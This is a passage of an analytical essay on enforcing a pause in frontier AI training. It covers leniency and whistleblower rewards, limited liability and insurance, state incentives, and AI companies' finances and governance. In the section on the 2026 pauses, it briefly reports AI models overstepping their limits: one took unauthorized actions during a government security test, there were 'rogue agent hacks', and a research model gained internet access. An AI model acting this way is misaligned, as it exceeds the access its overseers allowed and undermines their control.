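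Rewards lowered prices the most. Players reported 118 of 120 cartels in the first round, often after luring their partner into an agreement in order to undercut them and collect the reward. Partners could also have taken turns reporting and shared the money, but no pair did.

The players were mostly strangers playing for about €25 each, so the percentages are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. An earlier experiment with a one-round game also found that rewards did not deter cartels any better. But the pattern of players cheating and reporting together is worrying for a pause, since a company could do the same.

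### Paying individuals

An employee can break a cartel even if the companies trust one another. In July 2025 the Justice Department (2025) and the US Postal Service began offering rewards to individuals who report antitrust crimes. The program pays 15% to 30% of the money collected if the fines and other recoveries total at least $1 million.

The first award came in January 2026. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes a $1 million reward for information about EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars. EBLOCK had bought a company whose employees were rigging bids with another firm, and it did not stop them immediately. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, of which the informant received nearly a third. No later award appears to have been announced by early December. An official said the race to report is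 faster now because employees have a reason to reach the authorities before their companies do.

The crime must have some connection with the mail, but this requirement may be easy to meet. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the department was satisfied in the EBLOCK case because participants had mailed documents supporting the scheme.

Informants are usually not paid until a case is over. In October the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate program for reporting fraud, mainly against government programs, that pays $10,000 to $30,000 once a tip leads to criminal charges. Informants can still receive a larger reward later. A program for reporting breaches of an AI pause could pay even earlier, when inspectors confirm the breach, but $30,000 would hardly tempt an engineer who earns $400,000 a year.

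### When leniency undermines a pause and when it protects one

Leniency rewards companies for exposing a pause agreement if the agreement is illegal. A law that requires the pause can instead use leniency to reward people who expose secret training.

Suppose four companies agree to an illegal pause that costs their subscribers $200 million, or $50 million per company. Trebled damages would be $600 million. Under a 2004 law, a company that has received leniency and helps the plaintiffs owes only the actual damages from its own sales, so it would pay $50 million and the other three would owe the remaining $550 million. Leniency would be available only if prosecutors treated the pause as a crime, which is less likely if the companies announced it openly and sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

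A company that confesses must also stop taking part in the illegal agreement, which means competing on price again in an ordinary cartel but allows the company to resume training in a pause. A company could therefore prepare a large training run in secret, confess on the day it started and leave its rivals to face prosecution. In the laboratory, when leniency was available, 70% of the players who undercut their partners secretly reported them at the same time.

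Leniency threatens an announced pause less than a secret one, because the authorities already know about it. But a confession could still reveal what the companies said in private. The subscribers suing four AI companies over the alleged slowdown have no internal emails, and a company that cooperated with them could provide some.

The threat to report can also help an illegal pause survive, as it did among the players who faced only fines. If every signatory has incriminating emails, each can threaten to take the others to court for cheating. The threat works only if the company making it is willing to incriminate itself. Leniency makes the threat less risky to carry out, but it also gives the cheating company a reason to confess first.

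An antitrust exemption would make the agreement legal, so nobody could win leniency or a reward by reporting it. The exemption alone would not reward anyone for reporting a company that broke the pause. Congress could both make the pause legal and reward those reports by passing a statute that orders the companies to stop training, fines those that continue and pays informants from the fines.

American law currently offers a clearer reward for exposing an illegal pause than for exposing a breach of one. The main exception is when a company misleads investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million, and in 2023 it awarded one person $279 million. If a company told its shareholders it was keeping a pause while secretly training a model, its staff might be able to claim such a reward.

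### When one company cheats alone

A cartel needs at least two guilty companies, but one company can break a pause by itself, without worrying that an accomplice will confess first.

A regulator could still offer a lower penalty to a company that reports its own breach. Motta and Polo cite earlier research on individual offenders, who may prefer a certain, smaller penalty to the risk of a large one. If a company faces a $20 billion penalty and a 30% chance of detection, it expects to pay $6 billion on average. The regulator could therefore charge $6 billion to a company that confesses without lowering the expected cost of a breach. If it offered full immunity, the company could train in secret for three months and confess just before inspectors arrived. Even if the company handed over the model, its researchers would keep the knowledge they had gained.

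It is therefore safer to reward people who know about the breach but did not decide to commit it. An employee has a financial reason to report if

reward × chance that the report succeeds > expected loss from reporting.

Suppose an engineer expects to lose $5 million in pay and shares by reporting a breach, and thinks the report has a 25% chance of leading to a penalty. The reward would have to exceed $20 million to make up for that loss. That is 0.1% of a $20 billion fine, but a 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000. Weak penalties therefore neither deter the company nor fund a large enough reward for its staff to report it.

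Some engineers would report a dangerous training run without being paid, and others wouldn't report it for any amount of money because they believed in the company's mission. Rewards matter most for engineers who are uneasy about the run but have a lot to lose by reporting it.

A chip maker knows how many chips it sold and may know where they are, so it could report a hidden data centre, but it usually cannot tell what its customers are doing with the chips. A cloud host, which rents out data centres, can see how heavily the chips are used and how much data passes between them. This is often enough to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trying tasks, is harder to detect this way because much of the work looks like answering customers' questions.

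Cloud hosts would also need a strong reason to report a customer that pays them billions of dollars. Amazon and Google both host Anthropic's models and own part of the company, so reporting it would hurt them as investors too. Google also competes with Anthropic and might gain by accusing it. Companies that run their own data centres have no outside host to report them.

Congress could make hosts liable for knowingly helping customers break the pause. Such a breach would then have at least two guilty parties, and leniency for the first to confess would give each a reason to distrust the other. The law would also have to cover hosts that tried to avoid liability by not finding out what a customer was doing.

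### Inducements for a state's officials

Leniency works because the authority that can punish an offender can also promise not to. Neither the US government nor an international inspectorate could promise a Chinese official immunity in China. Only the Chinese government could, and if it ordered the secret programme, it would have a strong reason to punish the person who revealed it.

Even an explicit promise of immunity may be worthless. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then gave inspectors a huge collection of documents and admitted more about its biological weapons. Kamel returned in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

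A foreign government can offer asylum and money instead. Under a 1949 law, the United States can admit up to 100 people a year, including family members, for intelligence purposes, even if they would not normally qualify for entry. It also pays for information, and in 2003 it gave $30 million to the informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding.

It is hard to know how often such offers persuade someone to defect. In April 1953 American commanders in Korea offered $100,000 to the first pilot who brought them a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. A North Korean pilot, No Kum-sok, landed one near Seoul that September and received the money, but said he had never heard of the offer.

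A small effect could still matter. If the promise of a safe life abroad raised each witness's chance of reporting from 0.1% to 1%, the number of witnesses needed to deter a state in Gan's model would fall from 386 to 39. More Chinese researchers might want to move to the United States than American researchers to China, which could partly offset the advantage a closed country has in silencing its citizens.

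Beijing would find it hard to distinguish an American fund for Chinese defectors from an effort to recruit spies. Both governments could instead pay into a fund run by a neutral body and promise to let informants leave with their families. But a cheating government could stop them at the border, or restrict travel by everyone on the project beforehand.

A state can also confess to protect itself. In 2003 Libya was secretly buying equipment for enriching uranium from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It was already in talks with Britain and the United States when they intercepted a shipment of parts that October. In December Libya gave up its weapons programmes, and it later handed over evidence about Khan's network. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. This resembles leniency in a cartel case, where a firm may also confess after outsiders have found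 evidence.

Pakistan's president pardoned Khan in 2004, but the government never let foreign investigators question him. A domestic pardon can therefore protect a government's secrets as well as the person pardoned.

The Libyan approach might work for smaller countries in a pause led by the United States and China, since those two could impose sanctions and lift them. Neither has as much power over the other. Each could promise not to retaliate if the other admitted a breach, but by then the cheating state might have a model too valuable to give up.

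### False reports and damaged trust

Rewards may attract false reports as well as true ones. Suppose a company cheats in 5 of every 100 years, and an insider reports it in half of those years. Suppose also that somebody makes a false report in 5% of the honest years. Over the 100 years, inspectors would receive 2.5 true reports and 4.75 false ones, so only about a third would be true. If a reward doubled both kinds, inspectors would find more cheating but have twice as many reports to check.

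A regulator can limit the damage by paying only after it has confirmed the breach with other evidence, and by punishing people who lie. It should also refuse to pay anyone who planned the breach. Otherwise an employee could start a forbidden training run and then report it, much as the players in the experiment lured their partners into cartels.

False reports are more dangerous between states because a government may act on them before it can check them. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, invented a story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used it at the United Nations in February 2003 to argue for military action against Iraq. Janabi admitted eight years later that he had lied. If a similar false report persuaded a government to end an AI pause, its rival would probably resume work too.

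Distrust helps break up a cartel, but it harms a pause that people want to keep. Felstead suggests that AI companies tell one another about safety incidents and near misses so that all of them can learn from each one. They would be less willing to do so if a rival could collect a reward by reporting an honest mistake as a breach. A regulator could reduce this problem by paying individuals and suppliers but not competing companies, and by protecting companies that promptly disclose accidents.

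Rewards could also make managers trust their staff less. A company worried about informants might let fewer people see its training runs, shutting out some who would have noticed a safety problem. Unless the law also required a minimum number of witnesses, fewer employees would then have anything to report, even though the regulator was paying more for reports.

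## Limited liability and losses too large to pay

The threat of a fine or a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If damages exceed everything it owns, it goes bankrupt, and the victims normally cannot claim the rest from its shareholders, who under limited liability can lose only what they put into the company. This rule makes it safe for people to invest in businesses they do not run. It also lets shareholders collect all the profit from a dangerous decision while paying for only part of the harm.

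A company is called judgment-proof if it could not pay full damages for the harm it might cause. Even a company worth a trillion dollars is judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

### Why a company ignores what it cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a company that can reduce the chance of an accident by taking more care. The best level of care for society minimizes

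cost of care + chance of an accident × harm.

Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. But if the harm exceeds its assets, it loses only the assets, so it minimizes

cost of care + chance of an accident × its assets.

Shavell showed that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care, and none at all if it has few enough assets. It also takes on projects it would reject if it had to pay in full. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

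Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This can work better than strict liability when the company has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose, hypothetically, that an accident would do $1 billion of harm, the company has $400 million, and precautions costing $30 million would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. The precautions are worth taking because they prevent $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would skip them, because they would lower its expected payment by only $20 million (5% of $400 million). Under negligence, it would take them, because they would free it from liability and so save it an expected $40 million (10% of $400 million).

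However, a company that broke a private pause but took the usual precautions might owe nothing for an accident that followed. Negligence law governs how carefully a company does its work, not whether it does the work at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that American courts do not treat refraining from building an AI system as a reasonable precaution. A statute requiring the pause would help the victims, because American courts often accept the breach of a safety law as proof of negligence.

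### A trillion-dollar company's choice

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a training run with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $200 billion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion, or 5% of the total. If the run would earn it $50 billion, the company has an expected gain of $40 billion, while society as a whole has an expected net loss of $150 billion.

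The company can therefore accept the 1% estimate and still want to race. It also has no financial reason to limit the harm beyond $1 trillion, since a $40 trillion catastrophe would cost its shareholders no more than a $20 trillion one. Falling behind makes racing more tempting. If a rival's success had cut the company's value to $100 billion, its expected loss from the same run would be only $1 billion.

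An agreement between companies would correct only part of this. Three companies worth $1 trillion each would together count $3 trillion of the $20 trillion loss. The common rule in Gan's model of three racing companies also leaves out everyone else's losses, because it maximizes the companies' joint payoff. Companies might therefore have reason to end a pause too early, even if they all kept to it while it lasted.

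Weil notes that most of the expected harm from AI may come in cases where victims could not collect damages, and that no court could award any after human extinction. Executives would die too, which gives them a reason for caution that limited liability does not remove. But people accept small risks of death for wealth or a cause they believe in, and an executive who thinks a rival would be more reckless may see racing as the safer choice.

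### Insurance against a catastrophe

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for the danger in advance. In the example, a fair premium would be 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, so the company would cancel a run that earned only $50 billion. Shavell found that insurance also improves care if the insurer can observe it and adjust the premium. If the insurer cannot, insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer would pay for an accident out of its own assets instead of the company's. To observe the company's care, an AI insurer would probably need as much access as an embedded evaluator.

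No insurer could offer such a policy anyway. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion, which is 0.1% of the harm in the example. All American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thought in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion claim could bankrupt several AI startups. Such a claim is less likely to bankrupt Anthropic now that its revenue has reached tens of billions of dollars a year, but a much larger one still would.

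Existing insurance policies would cover very little of the losses from a catastrophe. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that insurers are adding exclusions for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness as one test of whether a loss is insurable. A company that secretly breaks a pause is taking a deliberate risk, so its insurer might refuse to pay, which would deter the company but leave the victims with less.

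### How the nuclear industry caps its losses

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires the operator of each large plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and these contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not committed to an amount.

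Victims gain a source of money that does not depend on one utility's finances. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly paid families' evacuation expenses, and claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million. The cap protects the operators, their suppliers and their investors, and victims or taxpayers bear any loss above it.

That loss could be large. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, more than four times the American cap. Japan had not capped the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay that much, and the state had to keep it solvent.

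A similar cap for AI would encourage companies to race. If it limited the trillion-dollar company's liability to $16 billion, its expected damages from the training run would fall from $10 billion to $160 million. Pooling could still give companies a reason to watch one another, but only a handful of frontier companies could share the cost, and the catastrophe might bankrupt them all.

### Larger assets and other people's money

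A government could instead allow only companies with enough assets to train frontier models. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell warns that such rules can exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. A company may be able to pay for the expected harm, which is small when accidents are rare, but not for the worst case. No company has $20 trillion, so a minimum that high would amount to a ban. A $1 trillion minimum would leave 95% of the harm uncovered and protect the largest companies from newcomers, which the FTC's chair suspects they want. It might still slow the race, since companies in Gan's model race less hard when they have fewer rivals.

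Courts could also make investors or directors pay. According to Shavell, this works best when they have assets of their own and can control what the company does. Most shareholders of a large company have no control over it, and unlimited liability would deter many of them from investing. Lenders who faced liability would charge more interest, which could leave the company with less of its own money at stake. Directors have more control, but even the richest could not pay for a catastrophe, and companies usually buy liability insurance for them.

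The threat of prison deters people regardless of how much they own. Congress could make it a crime to order a forbidden training run, so that prosecutors could act before the run hurt anyone. Shavell's reservation about criminal penalties is that they are costly for society to impose.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that courts can still deal with. The court would award punitive damages for the related disaster that might have happened, in addition to compensation. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach would be a natural candidate for such damages.

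The trillion-dollar company in the example would not have to pay for $190 billion of the expected harm. If the training run also had a 50% chance of causing a minor accident with the same underlying cause, punitive damages of $380 billion for that accident would add the missing $190 billion to the company's expected liability. If the chance were only 10%, the damages would have to be $1.9 trillion, more than the company could pay. For the method to work fully, the minor accident would have to be at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

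Weil accepts that this method would work badly if warnings were rare, and that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without preventing large ones. He would therefore award the damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the method would depend on inspectors and whistleblowers.

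Punitive damages for a near miss face serious legal obstacles. They require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. But the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the minor accident did $100 million of damage, punitive damages of $380 billion would be 3,800 times the compensation. Trout suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge companies for the risk beforehand. The government wouldn't have to wait for a near miss, but somebody would have to estimate the risk convincingly.

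### Lawsuits or rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay for an AI agent's actions, or how careful developers have to be. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

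Courts have begun to hear cases about individual harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims that a Character.AI chatbot was a defective product that contributed to her son's suicide. The case later settled, so no appeals court ruled on those claims.

Several bills would make developers easier to sue:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, as *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
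- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would help third parties sue developers. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products. Businesses that use a system could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

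None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. They would help victims win lawsuits, but most would not help victims collect from a bankrupt company. The AI LEAD Act would help a little more, because businesses could remain liable when a developer cannot pay. That would give businesses a reason to avoid reckless developers.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disagrees with commentators who see liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives. One advantage of liability is that it applies to companies outside a pause agreement. Shavell gives two reasons why safety regulation is an imperfect substitute for liability: the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a company that follows the rules does not pay for the remaining danger, so it may do too much dangerous work.

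A compulsory pause answers the second objection by limiting the work itself, and its fines come due while the company can still pay them. If a regulator had a 50% chance of catching the forbidden run in the example, a fine of just over $80 billion would wipe out the company's expected gain of $40 billion. The company could never pay $20 trillion, but it could probably pay that fine.

### Governments, foreigners and leaders

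A government has reason to count more of the harm than a company does. If Americans bore a quarter of the $20 trillion, roughly their country's share of the world economy, the US government would count $50 billion of the $200 billion expected loss, five times as much as the company. But if the harm were deaths spread evenly around the world, only about 4% of the dead would be American and 17% Chinese, so both governments would have reason to take risks that are bad for humanity as a whole.

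Courts do little to make governments take account of the harm they cause. Americans can sue their government for negligence under a 1946 law, but not over policy decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgment, or over injuries in foreign countries. In 1947 fertilizer from a government programme exploded in Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the government was immune, and the victims had to wait for Congress to approve compensation.

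Foreign governments also have broad immunity in American courts, and a judgment against one may be worth little. In 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic. China had not taken part in the case and rejected the ruling.

States sometimes pay one another for damage. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. A treaty made states liable for damage their spacecraft caused on the ground. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing for the far greater contamination from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

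Leaders may also have much less at stake than their countries. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli show that a leader who gets a larger share of a war's gains than of its costs may want a war that is bad for the country. A leader could want to break a pause for the same reason. Suppose a secret AI programme has an equal chance of gaining a country 100 or losing it 150, for an average loss of 25. A leader who will lose office unless the programme succeeds has a 50% chance of staying in power with it and none without it.

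George Downs and David Rocke explain in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994) why such a leader might prolong a losing war. Like the shareholders of a failing company, the leader has little left to lose. Argentina's military government faced protests and an economic crisis when it invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, although historians disagree about how much those problems drove the decision. The war killed 649 Argentines, and President Leopoldo Galtieri fell from power within days of the defeat.

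Private interests can also favour a pause. A dictator might give up an AI programme that would strengthen the country because he fears that the system, or the officials who control it, would replace him.

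## Investors, cash needs and stock market listings

A frontier company that pauses AI development has to explain the decision to its shareholders, unlike a dictator who gives up an AI programme. It also owes huge sums for computers it has agreed to rent. It might therefore break a pause because it needs money, even if it has no wish to get ahead of anyone.

### How a delay becomes dangerous

Computing is the largest expense, and much of it is fixed. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure over roughly two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of its contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

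If a pausing company's models fell behind a rival's, its revenue could shrink while its bills stayed the same. It would spend its savings first and then need new investors. If it had to raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the new investors would get about 3% of the company. If the delay had cut the valuation to $500 billion, they would get about 9%. Employees who receive much of their pay in shares would also lose money, so rivals could hire them more easily. If the company still ran short, missing one payment could put it in default on other contracts. Anthropic warns investors that it might then have to repay debts early and could lose access to computing.

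A pause could also lower a company's share price, because investors are paying mostly for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If a one-year pause only delayed all future profits by a year, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the company would lose about 9% of its value, or $136 billion. The loss could be far larger if a rival overtook it during that year.

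### How long Anthropic could wait

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how long it could survive without improving its models. By Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, it had $131 billion on hand. When it announced its share price, the company said it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which would add $79 billion before fees, for a total of about $210 billion.

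Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. It made an operating loss of $567 million after $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Its other costs were about $5.2 billion a month, less than its revenue, so at that rate it could wait indefinitely.

Costs will rise as more of the computing contracts take effect, and customers might leave. As long as costs exceed revenue, the money lasts for

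cash ÷ (monthly costs − monthly revenue).

| What happens to revenue | Full months if costs stay at $5.2 billion | Full months if costs double to $10.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | No limit | 44 |
| It falls 5% a month | 61 | 28 |
| It falls 10% a month | 51 | 25 |
| It stops at once | 40 | 20 |

The doubled costs and the rates of decline are assumptions. The estimate also leaves out spending on Anthropic's own equipment, and a default could cause trouble before the cash ran out. However, Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. A pause in training would free some chips, so the company could stop renting part of this computing and save up to $1.7 billion a month.

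Which row applies depends largely on whether rivals pause too. If they do, customers have no better model to switch to, and revenue should hold up fairly well. A company that pauses alone is more likely to end up in the lower rows. Even in those rows, Anthropic could last 20 months, so it could not honestly claim that the threat of bankruptcy forced it to break a pause of three or six months. The 36-month pause in Gan's model of two states would be much harder to fund. With doubled costs, Anthropic's money would last that long only if it kept most of its revenue.

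Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay. In the table's worst case, 90 days would cost Anthropic about $31 billion, or 15% of its cash. OpenAI does not appear to have published accounts that would allow the same calculation. A company that loses money on its existing customers would run out of cash much sooner.

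### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI disclosed on August 18 that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Kahn reported that some of the company's largest training runs were still on hold. OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model posed a critical cybersecurity risk. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

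Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, a model took unauthorized actions during a British government security test. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers left for a competitor. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

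Neither company's finances collapsed. Anthropic filed publicly for its listing on October 26 and sold its shares above the expected price range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its value had risen by about 47% since May, when investors valued it at $965 billion, not counting the new money it raised in November. It rose despite a forced interruption in June, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model.

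OpenAI's listing slipped to 2027, according to Parekh. Its pauses may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. A pause in training unreleased models would not have reduced sales that quickly. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', and mentions that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. So Astra still helped OpenAI win customers, even though OpenAI had delayed it for safety reasons. But the slowdown suggests that customers notice within months when a company falls behind, which would be a serious problem for any company that paused alone for a year.

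The 2026 pauses were a mild test because they lasted only weeks, which gave neither company long to pull ahead, and both kept selling their existing models. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its pause, so the pause may have helped it keep staff in the short run. He also thought market pressures would partly decide how long such efforts lasted.

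### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply that autumn, but probably not because of the pauses. On November 5 the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Shares fell across the industry, which suggests that investors were not punishing one company for pausing. If they had been, they should have moved their money to its rivals. OpenAI had also ended its second pause a month before the worst day. Talk of pacing may have added to doubts about future demand for chips, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the other worries.

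The fall still matters for a pause, because a company that has stopped improving its models and needs cash would have to sell shares at whatever price frightened investors would pay. Anthropic raised its $79 billion two weeks after the November 5 drop, but it was growing quickly then.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic told investors in its October filing that it may delay a model, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general release if tests show the model is too dangerous. This disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them about that possibility. But it covers only the release of models, not their use inside the company.

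Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. An investor could reasonably buy the shares expecting occasional delays but not a stop of a year or more.

### What company law allows

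Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to serve a public purpose as well as their owners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and "the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, a court will usually accept the balance directors choose if they are informed and have no personal stake in the decision. Directors could therefore order a costly pause, but they could also decide that going faster would benefit humanity more. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the public could not use such a lawsuit to force a pause.

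Public benefit corporation status may matter less than it seems, because directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion to give up profits now for the company's long-term good. It matters more in a takeover. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him. Ortutay notes that the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic. No court appears to have ruled on whether a public benefit corporation may stop its main business for safety reasons.

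Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in its performance. They elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust therefore may not be able to replace a majority of the board, and it cannot order a pause directly. Outside shareholders could sue to enforce the trust's terms only if together they had held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. A stake that size would cost roughly $100 billion at the listing price.

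But the trust can block some decisions to accept a model's risks. Sharma explains that Anthropic's chief executive and safety policy officer normally make these decisions, but the board and the trust must both approve if the two officers rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. The trustees could therefore reject the excuse a company would most likely give for breaking a pause, though they do not appear to have done so yet.

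At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a promise that the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. A foundation committee can also halt a model's release. These arrangements give OpenAI stronger legal permission to hold back than Anthropic has, although management seems to have decided on the 2026 pauses without the committee having to use its power.

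The nonprofit's control was tested in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of shares. Altman was back within five days. The board had not been trying to impose a pause, but directors who tried to would face the same threat.

Founders who control a company's votes can keep shareholders from voting down a pause the founders want. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, kept spending billions on virtual reality in 2022 while the share price fell by nearly two-thirds. Investors could not remove him, but he did cut 11,000 jobs. Anthropic's founders could use their votes in the same way to maintain a pause, or to keep racing.

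Revenue from existing models may be a better safeguard than any of these arrangements, because it reduces the need for new investors. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) argued that customers had built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their work that they would not easily switch to a better rival model. The slower growth in the third quarter suggests that this protection has limits.

### Why investors might welcome a pause for everyone

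Some investors could gain from a pause that binds the whole industry. Companies spend heavily on training partly because their rivals do, so if they all stopped, each could sell its current models for longer and avoid the cost of training new ones. Something similar happened after Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio, starting in January 1971. Tobacco companies no longer had to outspend one another on air, and the economist Woodrow Eckard found in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) that their profits rose.

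An AI company would save less than this suggests, because it would still owe the minimum payments on its computing contracts. Anthropic's costs, excluding the donation charges, were running at about $62 billion a year in the third quarter. Saving all of that would not offset the $136 billion that a one-year delay would cost in the earlier example. A pause could still benefit shareholders, because a catastrophe might make their shares worthless. If a one-year pause cut the chance of that by ten percentage points, shareholders would gain more than they lost from the delay.

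Investors in chip makers and data centre owners would probably object to a pause, because those companies would lose customers and gain little in return. If AI companies made more money by agreeing to invest less, the subscribers suing them would have a stronger case that the pause is a cartel.

### Whether a government can wait longer

A government can afford to wait much longer than a company, but it may be less willing to. It can tax, borrow and print money, and no computing supplier can bankrupt it. It could also help companies wait by covering their shortfalls. With doubled costs and steady revenue, Anthropic would be about $56 billion short each year, which is less than 1% of US federal spending. A law requiring a pause could instead suspend companies' minimum payments to their computing suppliers, who would then bear the loss. Voters might object to either measure as a bailout of some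 of the richest companies in the world.

Elections limit how long an American government can promise to pause. A three-year pause starting in January 2027 would outlast the current presidential term, and candidates in 2028 could accuse the government of letting China catch up. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. But voters could also press the government to keep the pause. An investor whom Kahn quotes complained in August that the public's negative view of AI was feeding opposition to data centres. China's leaders face no competitive national election, which makes a pause easier to keep, but they have promised their citizens growth and technological self-reliance.

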